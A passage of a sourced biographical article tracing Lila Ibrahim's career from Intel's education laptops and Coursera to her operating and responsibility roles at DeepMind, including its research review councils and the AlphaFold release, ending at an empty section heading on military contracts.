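# Lila Ibrahim: her career from Intel and Coursera to Google DeepMind

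## Engineering education and eighteen years at Intel, to 2010

Lila Ibrahim is an American electrical engineer and technology executive. She has been Google DeepMind's first chief AI readiness officer since January 2026. Google formed this artificial intelligence laboratory in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had owned since 2014, with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Ibrahim leads teams that work with industry, education, government and civil society to prepare them for more capable AI, according to *Lila Ibrahim*, a biography from Team4Tech, the education nonprofit she co-founded. She joined DeepMind in 2018 as its first chief operating officer, having spent most of her career until then at the chipmaker Intel.

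The dates below mostly follow the career list in Purdue University's alumni profile *Lila Ibrahim*. The Kleiner Perkins and Coursera years overlap in that list, and the Gannett post was a board seat.

| Years | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | Intel | Co-op student |
| 1993–1999 | Intel | Technical marketing engineer and technical account manager |
| 1999–2004 | Intel | Founder and director, International Intel Developer Forum |
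| 2004–2007 | Intel | Chief of staff to Craig Barrett |
| 2007–2010 | Intel | General manager, Emerging Markets Platform Group |
| 2010–2015 | Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers | Senior operating partner and chief of staff |
| 2013–2017 | Coursera | President, chief business officer and chief operations officer |
| 2015–2019 | Gannett | Board member |
| 2018–2026 | DeepMind (Google DeepMind from 2023) | Chief operating officer |
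| 2026– | Google DeepMind | Chief AI readiness officer |

The evidence for Ibrahim's career comes from releases and biographies published by employers and institutions, her own account in interviews, and independent reporting. The biographies warrant some caution because their subjects usually supply the facts, so two institutions that print the same figure may well have got it from the same source.

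### Purdue and the Pentium

Ibrahim grew up in Lafayette, Indiana, the home of Purdue University, and traces her choice of profession to her father, an electrical engineer. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, she recalled him coming home from work, setting out paper and coloured pencils, and drawing the designs of microchips for devices such as heart pacemakers. Engineering appealed to her as a "combination of art, math, and science that could benefit people", but she remembers having an "anti-computer mentality". While at high school, she was a research assistant in a Purdue lab that studied fruit fly DNA, according to Royle's (2026) Fortune profile, *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*.

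Ibrahim earned her bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Purdue in 1993. She chose Purdue partly for its co-op programme, in which students alternate between study and paid work at a company. In her second year she became the first Purdue student to do a co-op at Intel, according to the university. Her courses that year were the first she could not master easily, and she credits them with teaching her to ask for help. She still counts the co-op among her most important career decisions, and says that as a hiring manager she looks closely at students' work experience.

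At Intel she learned to program in assembly language, in which each line corresponds roughly to one processor operation. She worked on the chip that Intel later sold as the Pentium, which became a standard processor for personal computers in the 1990s. The extent of her role is unclear. An older Purdue University alumni biography, *Ms. Lila Ibrahim Liebat*, states that she joined Intel in 1990 as a design engineer for the Pentium. Announcing her appointment in *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level* (2018), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis called her a former "microprocessor designer and assembler programmer". She says she helped design the chip, which is probably the safest description, since she began as an undergraduate on a work placement. Assembly programming would fit writing test code better than drawing circuits, but neither she nor Purdue specifies which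 she did.

The usual figure of eighteen years at Intel is also imprecise. Ibrahim left in 2010, twenty years after her co-op began and seventeen after her degree. Adding only the months she worked as a student to those seventeen years would give a total close to eighteen.

### Japan and the developer forums

From 1993 to 1999 Ibrahim was a technical marketing engineer and technical account manager. People in such jobs work with both the engineers who design a chip and the companies that build products around it. They show those companies what the chip can do and solve problems that come up when they use it.

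The job took her to Japan, where she worked on two technologies that few people then knew: the DVD, the optical disc that would replace videotape, and USB, the common connector between computers and printers, keyboards and storage devices. Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that she made the move because she saw an opportunity that others did not. Purdue University's 2010 biography mentions only the DVD work, which it describes as enabling DVD standards for the PC industry. An older biography on the nonprofit's site, Team4Tech's *Lila Ibrahim*, credits her with "establishing" those standards. "Enabling" is more accurate, because many companies negotiate such a standard, and an Intel engineer's role was to make sure that PCs could play the discs.

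In her next job, she founded the international version of the Intel Developer Forum, a twice-yearly event at which Intel showed hardware and software developers its coming products so that they could design for them in advance. Biographies sometimes wrongly credit her with founding the whole programme. Intel (2003) described the forum in mid-2003 as being in its seventh year, which puts its start around 1997, two years before she took up the post. At the beginning of 2003, Intel (2003) listed spring conferences in San Jose, Tokyo, Taipei, Beijing, Bangalore and, for the first time, Berlin. While seeking exhibitors for the next round, Intel reported that the autumn event in San Jose had drawn 4,600 people and that the four conferences abroad, in Taiwan, mainland China, Russia and India, had record or near-record attendance. In 2000, while in this job, she took a two-month sabbatical to build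 a computer lab at the orphanage in Lebanon where her father grew up.

### Chief of staff to Craig Barrett

In 2004 Ibrahim became chief of staff to Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive. According to Purdue University, her job covered the technical, programme and public sides of his work with both Intel and the United Nations, where he chaired an alliance on information technology and development. Barrett gave more and more of his time to the UN role. Ferguson (2008) reported in *Intel Chairman Craig Barrett Talks Education, Technology at IDF* that by August 2008 he had made technology in education his main focus and was travelling the world to argue for it. Ibrahim herself moved from chips to education while working for him.

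Ibrahim was Barrett's chief of staff from 2004 to 2007, the dates Purdue University gives. Royle writes that before leaving Intel in 2010 she was "the chief of staff in charge of 85 ...", but the job was not her last at Intel and did not put her in charge of that many people. Barrett was chairman only from May 2005 to May 2009, according to Stanford eCorner's *Craig Barrett*, so nobody could have been his chief of staff at Intel in 2010. Ibrahim also had a different post by then. Willy Agatstein still headed Intel's Emerging Markets Platform Group in March 2007, but Intel quoted Ibrahim as the group's general manager in a product brief with a 2007 copyright line. She had the same title in March 2010, when the Anita Borg Institute (2010) announced an award to her, and Silicon Valley Watcher's *Anita Borg Institute Women of Vision Winners Announced* describes her as "previously" chief of staff.

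The 85,000 is presumably Intel's entire workforce, which Ibrahim never led. She worked for Barrett, who was chief executive for only part of her time as his aide. Paul Otellini succeeded him in May 2005.

### A digital village in the Amazon

The largest project of her years with Barrett was the Digital Village Initiative, which both Purdue and Team4Tech say she led. It was part of Intel's World Ahead programme, a plan to spend $1 billion over five years on computers and internet access in developing countries. Takahashi (2006), in *Going to Amazon*, called the programme philanthropic, while Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel To Seed Developing Markets with $1 Billion* (2006) presented it as an attempt to raise demand for personal computers in emerging markets. It was both, and Intel also had an interest in the choice of technology, because it was promoting WiMAX, a long-range form of wireless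 internet, and needed somewhere to show it working.

Parintins, a Brazilian city of about 114,000 people on an island in the Amazon, suited that purpose well. No road reaches it, and Manaus, the nearest large city, is twelve hours away by boat. Parintins had one hospital and 32 doctors. Of its 190 public schools, 61 had a power line and one had a computer lab with internet access, according to Intel's fact sheet *The Making of the Most Remote Digital City*.

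According to the chronology in the same fact sheet, Intel's team met the mayor on 12 July 2006 and toured the sites with him; some schools lacked chairs, electricity and water. The team wrote the plan and specifications in two weeks and was training teachers and doctors by the end of the fifth week. The network went live at the end of August. A satellite link carried the connection to the island, a 300-foot WiMAX tower spread it across the city, and Wi-Fi at each site passed it on to the computers. Barrett flew in for the dedication on 20 September, where Intel (2006) promised similar projects in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

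The installation was small for the city. Takahashi counted 65 donated computers, shared among the hospital, a community centre and two schools. Intel certified 24 teachers and expected just over 1,000 of the city's more than 37,000 pupils to get internet access at school.

Barrett went back in December 2007, and Intel published its results in *Positive Outcomes in Remote Brazil Digital Village Prompt Expansion*. The medical results were more concrete than the educational ones. Specialists in Manaus had seen nearly 100 Parintins patients by video link, or six or seven a month, mostly for skin conditions, and the city planned to build a larger telemedicine clinic. This was a real gain for people who would otherwise have had to travel by boat. Intel had only anecdotes about education. Pupils showed Barrett a research project they had done on the computers, and a history teacher said parents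 had noticed a change in how their children thought about studying.

Ibrahim's own contribution is hard to determine from outside Intel. Intel's fact sheet credits two of its Latin American managers, Oscar Clarke and Ricardo Carreon, with choosing the city, and neither it nor the two press releases mentions her. That is normal for an aide whose chairman gives the speeches, but the evidence that she led the initiative therefore comes from biographies. Intel also used the model in Egypt. Daily News Egypt's *Intel to spend $1 billion to develop tech-education* described Barrett opening another "digital village" at Osseem, outside Cairo, with WiMAX and school computer labs, as part of a plan to give Egypt 8,000 computers and train 650,000 of its teachers.

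### The Classmate PC and its rival

In 2007 Ibrahim became head of Intel's Emerging Markets Platform Group, which was based in China and researched, engineered and marketed products for developing countries. (The group appears in Purdue's list as the Education Platform Group and in a biography of her successor, Kapil Wadhera, as the Education Market Platforms Group; it seems to have changed names.) Its main product was the Classmate PC, a small, rugged laptop for primary school pupils.

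Intel produced a reference design for the Classmate and left local manufacturers to adapt it, build it around an Intel processor and sell it under their own brands. The design predated Ibrahim's tenure. Intel had shown prototypes in 2006 and begun pilots in 2007, and there had been 30 pilots in 28 developing countries by the time Scientific American published *New Tech Makes Classroom Computers a Reality Worldwide*.

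Her group kept revising the machine by watching children use it. Intel sent social scientists into classrooms, where they noticed that pupils wanted to carry their computers around, which is awkward with an open laptop. Intel then developed a version with a swivelling touch screen that folded flat into a tablet and ignored the child's resting palm. Ibrahim presented it in 2008 and told reporters that existing Classmates averaged $350 each in bulk and that the new one would cost more at first, according to CRN's *Look Out OLPC, Intel's New Classmate Is A Tablet*. At the launch in January 2009, Intel also introduced the Intel Learning Series, a package of hardware, software and services from more than 100 companies (Intel, 2009). Ibrahim said at the launch that only 5 per cent of the world's 1.3 billion school-age children had access to a PC or the internet.

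That figure could serve as a moral argument or a market forecast, and this ambiguity was at the root of Intel's quarrel with One Laptop per Child. The nonprofit, founded by Nicholas Negroponte, had its own cheap school laptop, the XO, and Negroponte persistently criticized Intel's for-profit alternative. Intel was a partner in his project for a time but left in early 2008 after a public dispute. eWeek quoted the analyst Roger Kay, who thought the Classmate might well help schoolchildren and would also introduce Intel to millions of new customers, the "Second Billion" of computer users. Asked about the rivalry, Ibrahim told CRN that the two sides shared a vision and that there was "room for different products that accomplish that".

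### Portugal

The biggest early customer was the Portuguese government. On 30 July 2008 Prime Minister José Sócrates and Barrett launched the Magellan Initiative in Lisbon, with a plan to supply 500,000 laptops to elementary school pupils, as Intel (2008) announced. By comparison, One Laptop per Child's orders from all countries then came to about 622,000, according to CDRinfo's *Intel to Provide 500,000 Classmate PCs to Portugal* (2008).

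Portugal's Ministry of Public Works, Transportation and Communications was in charge of getting the laptops to pupils, while Intel designed them and advised on infrastructure and training, according to the copy of Intel's release in Lupa.cz's *Intel*. A Portuguese company, JP Sá Couto, built them under the name Magalhães. Families got them free or far below the market price, with an optional cheap internet subscription. Two months after the launch, Venezuela agreed to buy a million more from JP Sá Couto, eWeek reported.

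Purdue University credits Ibrahim personally, saying she "delivered 400,000 computers in Portugal and trained 30,000 teachers in one year". Team4Tech attributes the same numbers to a national initiative, which is fairer, given how much of the work the ministry and the manufacturer did. The figure of 400,000 computers is plausible, since the target was half a million, but the figure of 30,000 teachers is doubtful. In a June 2011 presentation, Kapil Wadhera, who took over her group, gave the Portuguese total as 10,000 teachers and technology coordinators (Wadhera (2011), in *Intel Learning Series*). The larger number may include teachers from other Intel courses or from Portugal's separate laptop scheme for older students. Otherwise it is too high, and Intel's later count of 10,000 is preferable.

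There is little evidence on whether the children learned more. The outcomes on Wadhera's slide were that most pupils in grades 1 to 6 had a Classmate, that about 1,500 jobs and €2.3 billion of economic activity had followed by 2010, and that children felt "empowered" to look things up and solve problems. None of these measures attainment. Outside Intel, Cardoso (2013), in a thesis for the Catholic University of Portugal, studied the programme's reach in the municipality of Viseu by questioning 254 pupils, 89 teachers, eight parents and a computer technician, and by reviewing the official documents of eight groups of schools. A survey like that can show whether people used the laptops and what they thought of them, but showing an effect on learning would require test results and a comparison with children who had no laptop or with the years before the programme.

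Intel did have more general evidence from a survey of around 2,700 teachers in 15 countries. Almost 80 per cent said that classroom technology made pupils more interested in learning, and 57 per cent believed that it improved their academic performance, according to Silicon UK's *Teachers Want Laptops In The Classroom*. These are teachers' opinions, collected by a company that sold laptops, and even so, many fewer teachers saw a benefit for performance than for interest.

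Ibrahim made her fullest case for the work in an interview for that article in early 2010. She criticised the old computer lab because pupils left their lessons to study computing and "the computer became the subject itself". A laptop on every desk could instead support the English or science lesson. She argued that when a teacher asks whether a class has understood an equation, no one will say they haven't, but a ten-minute quiz that the computer marks will show who is lost, and the teacher can then set different work for different pupils. She told Silicon UK that hardware was only the first step and that schools also needed trained teachers, an internet connection and software that fitted the local curriculum, which was why her group worked with about 65 local PC companies. She thought that over the previous 18 months governments had begun to treat school technology as an investment in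 national competitiveness rather than a cost.

More than 50 countries adopted the Learning Series under Ibrahim's leadership, according to Purdue University. Wadhera was acting general manager by April 2010, according to Intel's announcement of the next Classmate, and Ibrahim joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in July 2010. The business kept growing after she left. By June 2011, Wadhera was reporting over four million Classmate PCs, with Argentina partway through distributing more than 1.5 million.

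## Venture capital, Coursera and Team4Tech, 2010 to 2017

Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in young companies in return for part-ownership, recruited Ibrahim from Intel in July 2010. She joined as a partner leading operations and business development, according to her older Team4Tech biography.

Ibrahim was an operating partner at Kleiner. Operating partners at a venture capital firm usually come in after an investment and help the company with its operations, for example by finding managers, setting targets or sorting out its technology, while investing partners choose which companies to back, negotiate the price and often take a seat on the board. Purdue University lists her as senior operating partner and chief of staff; she had already been chief of staff under Barrett. Purdue's award citation credits her with creating performance management frameworks,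 business models and operating processes for venture capital and technology companies, though it does not separate her work at Kleiner from the rest of her career. According to Gannett (2015), the newspaper publisher whose board she later joined, she worked on both Kleiner's digital investments and its "greentech" (environmental technology) investments.

Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that she had spent her whole time at Intel starting new things inside a large company, and was curious to work with people who started their own. At Kleiner she listened to Mary Meeker, a partner well known for her analysis of the internet business, question founders. But Ibrahim "really missed" building things herself, and calls herself "an operator at heart". In 2013 she took a job at a company Kleiner had invested in.

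### Coursera

Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller, two Stanford computer scientists, founded Coursera in January 2012 to offer university courses online. They had considered making it a nonprofit, according to *New CEO at Coursera Comes From Financial Tech, Not Higher Ed* (Young, 2017). Universities supplied the teaching, and anyone could enrol free in what people were starting to call MOOCs, or massive open online courses. The site opened that April. Sixteen months later, it had 86 partner institutions, hundreds of classes and 4.4 million learners, according to Koller and Ng in *Welcoming Lila Ibrahim to Coursera*. By Ibrahim's account, it had about 40 employees. One of its few sources of income was Signature Track, which charged students for identity-verified certificates.

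Ibrahim had worked closely with Coursera's founders, Koller and Ng, for a year before she joined the company. They announced that she would remain an operating partner at Kleiner, which partly owned Coursera. EdSurge's *Coursera's New Prez* (2013) pointed out that Kleiner's leading investor, John Doerr, already sat on Coursera's board. Doerr would later introduce her to DeepMind. Her tie to Kleiner loosened gradually after she joined Coursera. Coursera described her in a later interview as a "strategic advisor" to the firm, and Purdue's list gives 2015 as the end of her time there.

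She started in August 2013 as Coursera's first president, sharing an executive office with Koller and Ng, who were joint chief executives. VentureBeat reported that her job was to run engineering and internal operations, while Koller looked after the universities and Ng handled business development. This arrangement lasted about eight months. In March 2014 Coursera (2014) announced that Richard Levin, who had retired as president of Yale the previous summer, would become chief executive. Koller became president, and Ibrahim became chief business officer, responsible for business development, growth, marketing and finance.

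Her third title was chief operations officer, according to Gannett's 2017 notice to shareholders. The financial site Zonebourse dates that post from May 2016 to November 2017, but these months are less certain than the title. By November 2017, both founders had left full-time work at Coursera. Ng joined the Chinese internet company Baidu in May 2014, and Koller joined the biotechnology company Calico in August 2016.

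When Coursera announced Levin's appointment, it had 7 million learners, 108 partner institutions and more than 600 courses. By June 2017 it had 26 million learners and revenue of over $60 million a year, and its staff had grown from 65 to nearly 300 since he took over, according to *Coursera Gets a New CEO*, an article from Class Central, a guide to online courses.

Most learners still paid nothing. One example is the University of Illinois's online business degree, which Coursera hosted. Its material had attracted 1.2 million people by autumn 2017, but only 49,000 (about 4 per cent) had pursued certificates and 800 the degree itself, Fellingham reported in *Human Learning #25*, a newsletter on online education.

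It is hard to say how much Ibrahim contributed to the growth. Class Central attributes it to Levin's period as chief executive. She was in charge of marketing and growth for the first two of his three years, so she presumably contributed a good deal, but Coursera had been adding users very quickly before she arrived, and its supply of courses depended on the universities. When Coursera asked her how it had built a workforce that was nearly 45 per cent women, she credited the company's social mission and a habit of open discussion that the founders had brought from academia.

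Ibrahim held two outside posts during these years. One was on the National Advisory Council on Innovation and Entrepreneurship, which advises the US Secretary of Commerce. She was a member from 2014 to 2016, according to the Economic Development Administration, the Commerce Department agency that supports the council.

The other was at Gannett, the owner of USA Today, which in 2015 was separating its newspapers from its television stations. It picked Ibrahim for the newspaper company's board, and the incoming chief executive, Robert Dickey, called her "deeply connected in Silicon Valley". She stayed for four years. In May 2019 shareholders re-elected her and seven others, rejecting candidates from MNG, a rival newspaper group controlled by a hedge fund, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Gannett shareholders reject hedge fund’s board candidates*. Gannett merged with another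 publisher, New Media, that November. New Media took six of the nine seats on the combined board, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, and Ibrahim was not among the three directors from Gannett.

### Leaving Coursera

Coursera changed chief executive again in June 2017, appointing Jeff Maggioncalda, who came from financial technology. The company had just raised another $64 million. On 30 October the technology news site Recode reported that Coursera had "ousted" several senior executives. According to a summary by EdSurge (2017), as many as 40 people had left, about 13 per cent of the staff, including the general counsel and the heads of operations, marketing, product and finance. EdSurge gave only job titles, but Fellingham listed the executives by name, including Ibrahim.

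Coursera disputed the 13 per cent figure. A representative told EdSurge that the reorganisation had affected less than 5 per cent of roles. Forty people out of nearly 300 is about 13 per cent, but according to Fellingham the company also said that these were not layoffs, because it would refill the positions. The lower figure may therefore leave out the roles of people it planned to replace.

Accounts also differ on who made the decision. Fellingham wrote that the executives had "resigned", but Class Central's review of the year, *Coursera's 2017*, said that Maggioncalda "pushed out some of the existing leadership". Coursera said publicly that the changes simplified its structure, and Fellingham guessed that Maggioncalda did not think the old team suited his goals. Neither explanation is about Ibrahim in particular.

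Ibrahim does not mention the reorganisation in her own account. She told Masters of Scale that she had been at Coursera for a while, was approaching fifty and wanted to think carefully about the next part of her career. She planned to take a year off to work on her nonprofit. That could be true whether she resigned or Maggioncalda asked her to leave, and there is no good evidence to show which happened.

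### Team4Tech

Ibrahim traces the nonprofit, Team4Tech, to the computer lab she built at her father's old orphanage in Lebanon during her sabbatical in 2000. The orphanage had about a thousand students, who had less access to books and teachers than she had had in Indiana. By 2010 she had set up three labs, according to Purdue University.

Ibrahim founded Team4Tech in 2013, shortly before moving to Coursera, with Julie Clugage, who had a similar background. Clugage had taught for two years after college at a rural secondary school in Guatemala and set up its first computer lab, as she recounts in *Team4Tech*, a profile for MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports social ventures. They planned to bring money and skilled employees from technology companies to local education nonprofits, which already knew the pupils. Clugage writes that "throwing technology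 at the problem isn't the solution". Ibrahim had made a similar argument at Intel, where she said laptops were of little use without trained teachers and suitable software.

A nonprofit can join Team4Tech's online community for free and use its courses and teaching materials. For more help, it can send staff on a group course of six to eight weeks or ask for two or three volunteers to advise on a small task by video. The closest relationship is a partnership of three to five years, with an annual grant, coaching from a regional director and larger teams of volunteers, some of whom travel to the site. In the year to June 2025, 37 such partners shared $534,000 in grants, according to Team4Tech's *FY2025 Impact Report* (2026). That is an average of about $14,000 each.

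One example of this volunteering is a project for Reap Benefit, an Indian nonprofit that encourages young people to work on local problems. At a design workshop in February 2025, employees of the software company Guidewire and the consultancy EY sketched improvements to Reap Benefit's learning platform, WhatsApp messages and mentoring. A volunteer team then developed the ideas in a longer project and finished the work in Bengaluru. Because Reap Benefit needed more mentoring capacity, the volunteers built a chatbot that answers young people's questions by searching a collection of learning resources.

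The partnership with Kenya Connect, which serves more than 18,000 students in a rural county, has lasted longer. Since 2021 Team4Tech has given it $60,000, which it has spent on computers, software, Lego kits, better internet connections and teacher training. Over three projects, 83 volunteers helped to open a makerspace, wrote a 3D printing curriculum and ran a week-long camp for 50 primary pupils. Team4Tech also introduced Kenya Connect to the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity, which trained 239 teachers in coding. Those teachers then taught more than 10,000 students.

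Team4Tech's headline figure is much larger. In Team4Tech (2025), an account of its annual celebration that November, it said that its community was building skills for over 49 million learners through 1,200 nonprofits. This figure counts everyone the member organisations say they reach in all their work. Joining is free, and an organisation with a million pupils can add all of them to the total when one employee takes a course. The online community has only about 3,500 individual members, who make around 3,350 visits a month in total, or roughly one each. The number of learners Team4Tech says it has affected directly is a better guide to its own work. According to MIT Solve, it affected more than 130,000 through some 50 partners between 2013 and 2024. The founders had aimed for 100,000 in ten years and passed that in June 2021, two years early.

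Evidence on what pupils learned is thin. Team4Tech finds statistically significant gains when it tests people before and after its workshops, but these are adults rating their own skills. The evidence on pupils comes mainly from partners' reports. Most of the children at the Kenyan camp had never used a computer, and by the end of the week they could do "physical computing" (programming devices such as lights and sensors). In Rwanda, a girls' science school that has worked with Team4Tech since 2017 sends 96 per cent of its students to university, compared with 8 per cent of high school graduates nationally. Without the school's earlier rate, it is impossible to tell how much Team4Tech added.

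The finances are easier to check because US nonprofits must file tax returns. The table's figures through 2024 come from those returns, as published in ProPublica's *Team4 Tech Foundation*, and the 2025 figures come from the annual report.

| Year to June | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $107,654 | $66,996 |
| 2017 | $774,428 | $674,769 |
| 2021 | $1,799,162 | $1,289,172 |
| 2024 | $4,234,465 | $2,797,188 |
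| 2025 | $3,593,204 | $3,732,595 |

Grants and contracts made up 59 per cent of the 2025 revenue, and corporate project sponsors contributed another 30 per cent. About four-fifths of the spending went on programmes. The balance sheet in the same annual report appears to be wrong, because its net assets of $1,265,927 exactly match those in the June 2023 tax return. The June 2024 return shows net assets of $2,694,143, so after a deficit of about $139,000, the true figure for June 2025 was probably nearer $2.5 million.

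Ibrahim took no pay from Team4Tech in any year for which ProPublica lists officers' compensation, from 2015 to 2024. She chaired the board throughout that period and seems to have stepped down as chair between May 2025 and March 2026. A Team4Tech biography still listed her as chair in May 2025, but she signs the opening letter of the annual report dated March 2026 as chair emerita, an honorary title for a former chair. The report's list of directors still has her as chair, but it is probably out of date. It also lists her as DeepMind's chief operating officer, a job she had left by then, and her current Team4Tech biography gives her title as chair emerita.

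## Chief operating officer of DeepMind, 2018 to 2025

Ibrahim's planned year off after Coursera ended when she did John Doerr a favour. She had been his chief of staff at Kleiner Perkins, and he was also a director of Alphabet, Google's parent company. She told Masters of Scale that Doerr asked her to meet one entrepreneur (presumably Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive) and that she agreed to a single meeting.

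She was unsure about the job. She had no background in machine learning, and DeepMind was in London while she lived in Silicon Valley. She spent about 50 hours in interviews before deciding. Royle dates the interviews to 2017, which leaves only two months after Coursera's reorganisation in late October, so some may have happened while she still worked at Coursera. One of her interviewers was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In the Financial Times' *DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim* (2021), she recalled going home afterwards and asking herself whether she could do this work and still put her twin daughters to bed with a clear conscience.

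Hassabis announced the appointment on 11 April 2018. He wrote that DeepMind tried to combine the long-term thinking of a scientific institution with the pace of a start-up, and that Ibrahim would help him "design, build and manage our next phase of growth". He cited her experience of running organisations, her technical background and her interest in social impact. She had no AI expertise, and she told the Financial Times that it took her a while to understand anything past the first six minutes of some research meetings. She decided that DeepMind had hired her for her 30 years in technology, and that it already had plenty of AI experts.

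### From engineering to government relations

In her first years Ibrahim ran much of the lab's technical organisation. Her biography for the technology advisory firm Constellation Research listed her teams as including engineering, virtual environments (the simulated worlds in which DeepMind trained its systems), programme management and operations. By July 2021, three years after she joined, the staff had doubled to more than 1,000 people in four countries. About half of them, including engineers and scientists, worked under her, according to the Financial Times.

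One of her first problems was how to measure the success of a company that sold almost nothing to the public. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million on revenues of £266 million, all of which came from other Alphabet companies. The revenue therefore reflected what Alphabet was willing to pay rather than what DeepMind's work would have earned on the open market. Ibrahim argued that Alphabet saw the lab as a long-term investment that also returned some commercial value. Her example was WaveNet, a DeepMind speech-generation system that Google had built into its voice assistant.

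Recruitment was also difficult because Apple, Amazon and Facebook wanted the same researchers, and senior scientists could reportedly earn around £500,000 a year. Ibrahim said DeepMind's pay was competitive but people also stayed for its mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks.

*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the April 2023 merger with Google Brain as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind in the AI race. DeepMind had mostly published research, but now it also built Gemini, the models behind Google's AI assistant. Ibrahim called the new unit "the engine room of Google in the AI era", according to Business Insider's *Lila Ibrahim helps run Google's AI 'engine room'* (2024). The unit was also much bigger than before, partly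 because it had absorbed Google Brain's researchers. In 2024, nearly 200 employees made up about 5 per cent of the staff, which implies a total of roughly 4,000.

Her job moved away from engineering. Her World Economic Forum biography, written after the merger, lists operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and people and culture. By 2025 her biography for the Milken Institute, a think tank whose speakers write their own, listed partnerships, social impact, external affairs, ethics and responsibility, legal, communications and government relations. That year she told Masters of Scale that she still ran central operations and also oversaw responsibility and "frontier safety", which deals with severe risks from the most capable models. These are all her own descriptions, so they are good evidence of which departments reported to her but little evidence of how much she decided.

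### Reviewing research for harm

DeepMind had not always thought about misuse in advance. In 2016 it developed a very accurate system for reading lips from video, which could help deaf people but also let someone eavesdrop from a distance. The Financial Times pointed out that DeepMind had not acknowledged the risks to privacy and security. Ibrahim made it part of her job to turn the company's ethical principles into a routine that researchers would follow.

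The standard was DeepMind's Operating Principles. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), which Ibrahim co-wrote, lists all ten. Six were commitments, such as social benefit, scientific integrity and accountability to people. The other four were kinds of work that DeepMind would refuse: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, certain surveillance technologies, and anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

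Ibrahim set up a societal impact team from several disciplines to discuss a project's possible effects with its researchers. She told the Financial Times that this was a "cultural hurdle". Scientists were used to making claims they could support, and were afraid of guessing wrongly how someone might use their work. The team tried to run the meetings so that scientists could speculate without embarrassment.

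An Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. They could suggest that a team change its work, slow it down or consult people outside the company. DeepMind brought in privacy specialists, bioethicists and social psychologists when it lacked the expertise itself.

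It is unclear how much power the committee had. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that it "endorsed" the plan for releasing AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, but they give no example of a project it stopped. A review body can be useful by improving projects, but its independence is hard to judge without knowing what happens when it objects to something the company badly wants.

After the merger, Ibrahim co-chaired the main review body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, with Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The council seems to be the old committee under a new name, since the company calls it "longstanding". Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council, which worked with Ibrahim's on extreme risks from future systems. By Ibrahim's account, an interdisciplinary group reviewed all of Google DeepMind's models,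 as well as new areas of research while the company was still identifying them. The group asked what could go right as well as what might go wrong.

The Responsibility and Safety Council judged projects against Google's AI Principles, which Google's management could rewrite. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), an interview from shortly after Ibrahim signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, still described the Operating Principles as the lab's own guide. The change from the Operating Principles to Google's AI Principles made little difference while both documents ruled out the same things.

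### Releasing AlphaFold

The best-documented case of the review process is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Finding one structure by experiment could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the structure from the amino acid sequence. DeepMind entered it in a 2020 assessment, in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have only recently discovered. While preparing for the assessment, the team realised that AlphaFold might be good enough to change biology and began to plan how to share it.

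DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The company began cautiously because someone might use knowledge of proteins to cause harm. The experts thought AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, since many practical barriers would remain. Many of the experts argued strongly for free access.

They also changed what DeepMind published. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions with low scores, presumably because a wrong structure could mislead a biologist. The experts advised keeping them and marking them clearly, so that biologists would know when to trust a prediction and when to try another method. A low score can also be informative in itself, because it is a good sign that a protein is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape.

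The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in Nature with open source code, and soon added an online tool for people who did not want to run the code themselves. On 22 July 2021 it opened a free database with EMBL-EBI, a public European institute for biological data. The first version covered human proteins, and by September 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all catalogued proteins. The experts had also worried that well-funded fields would benefit most, so DeepMind worked directly with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which studies illnesses such as Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. When the company later noticed low usage in Africa, it helped train local researchers who could then teach others.

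More than a million researchers had used the database by February 2023, according to TNW, and in 2025 Ibrahim put the figure at over 2.9 million. She also estimates that AlphaFold did about a billion years of research, which is roughly the number of known proteins multiplied by the four or five years a doctoral student might need to work out the structure of each. This exaggerates the gain, because a prediction, especially one with a low confidence score, is not equivalent to a measured structure, and nobody would have tried to measure every protein.

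In September 2022 DeepMind knew of no misuse. The consultation seems to have worked well, and outsiders changed the company's mind about low-confidence predictions. But AlphaFold was a fairly easy test because the experts saw little danger, free access suited the scientists, and DeepMind did not have to turn away a large customer. The account also comes from the people who ran the process.

### Autonomy from Alphabet

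Ibrahim told the Financial Times in July 2021 that she had wondered when she joined whether there would be tension with Alphabet, "and there hasn't been". She said DeepMind had as much autonomy as it needed so far, and gave the example of setting its own performance goals.

Less than three months earlier, Alphabet had ended talks with DeepMind's senior managers, who wanted more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May 2021, and *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised its findings. Alphabet rejected the managers' proposals, which included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

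Her answer is hard to reconcile with this. She may have meant only day-to-day management, where DeepMind did have a lot of freedom. But "no tension" was wrong as a description of the whole relationship, and a chief operating officer would presumably have known about the talks. The outside reporting deserves more weight because she was speaking on the record about her employer's owner.

### The dispute over military contracts

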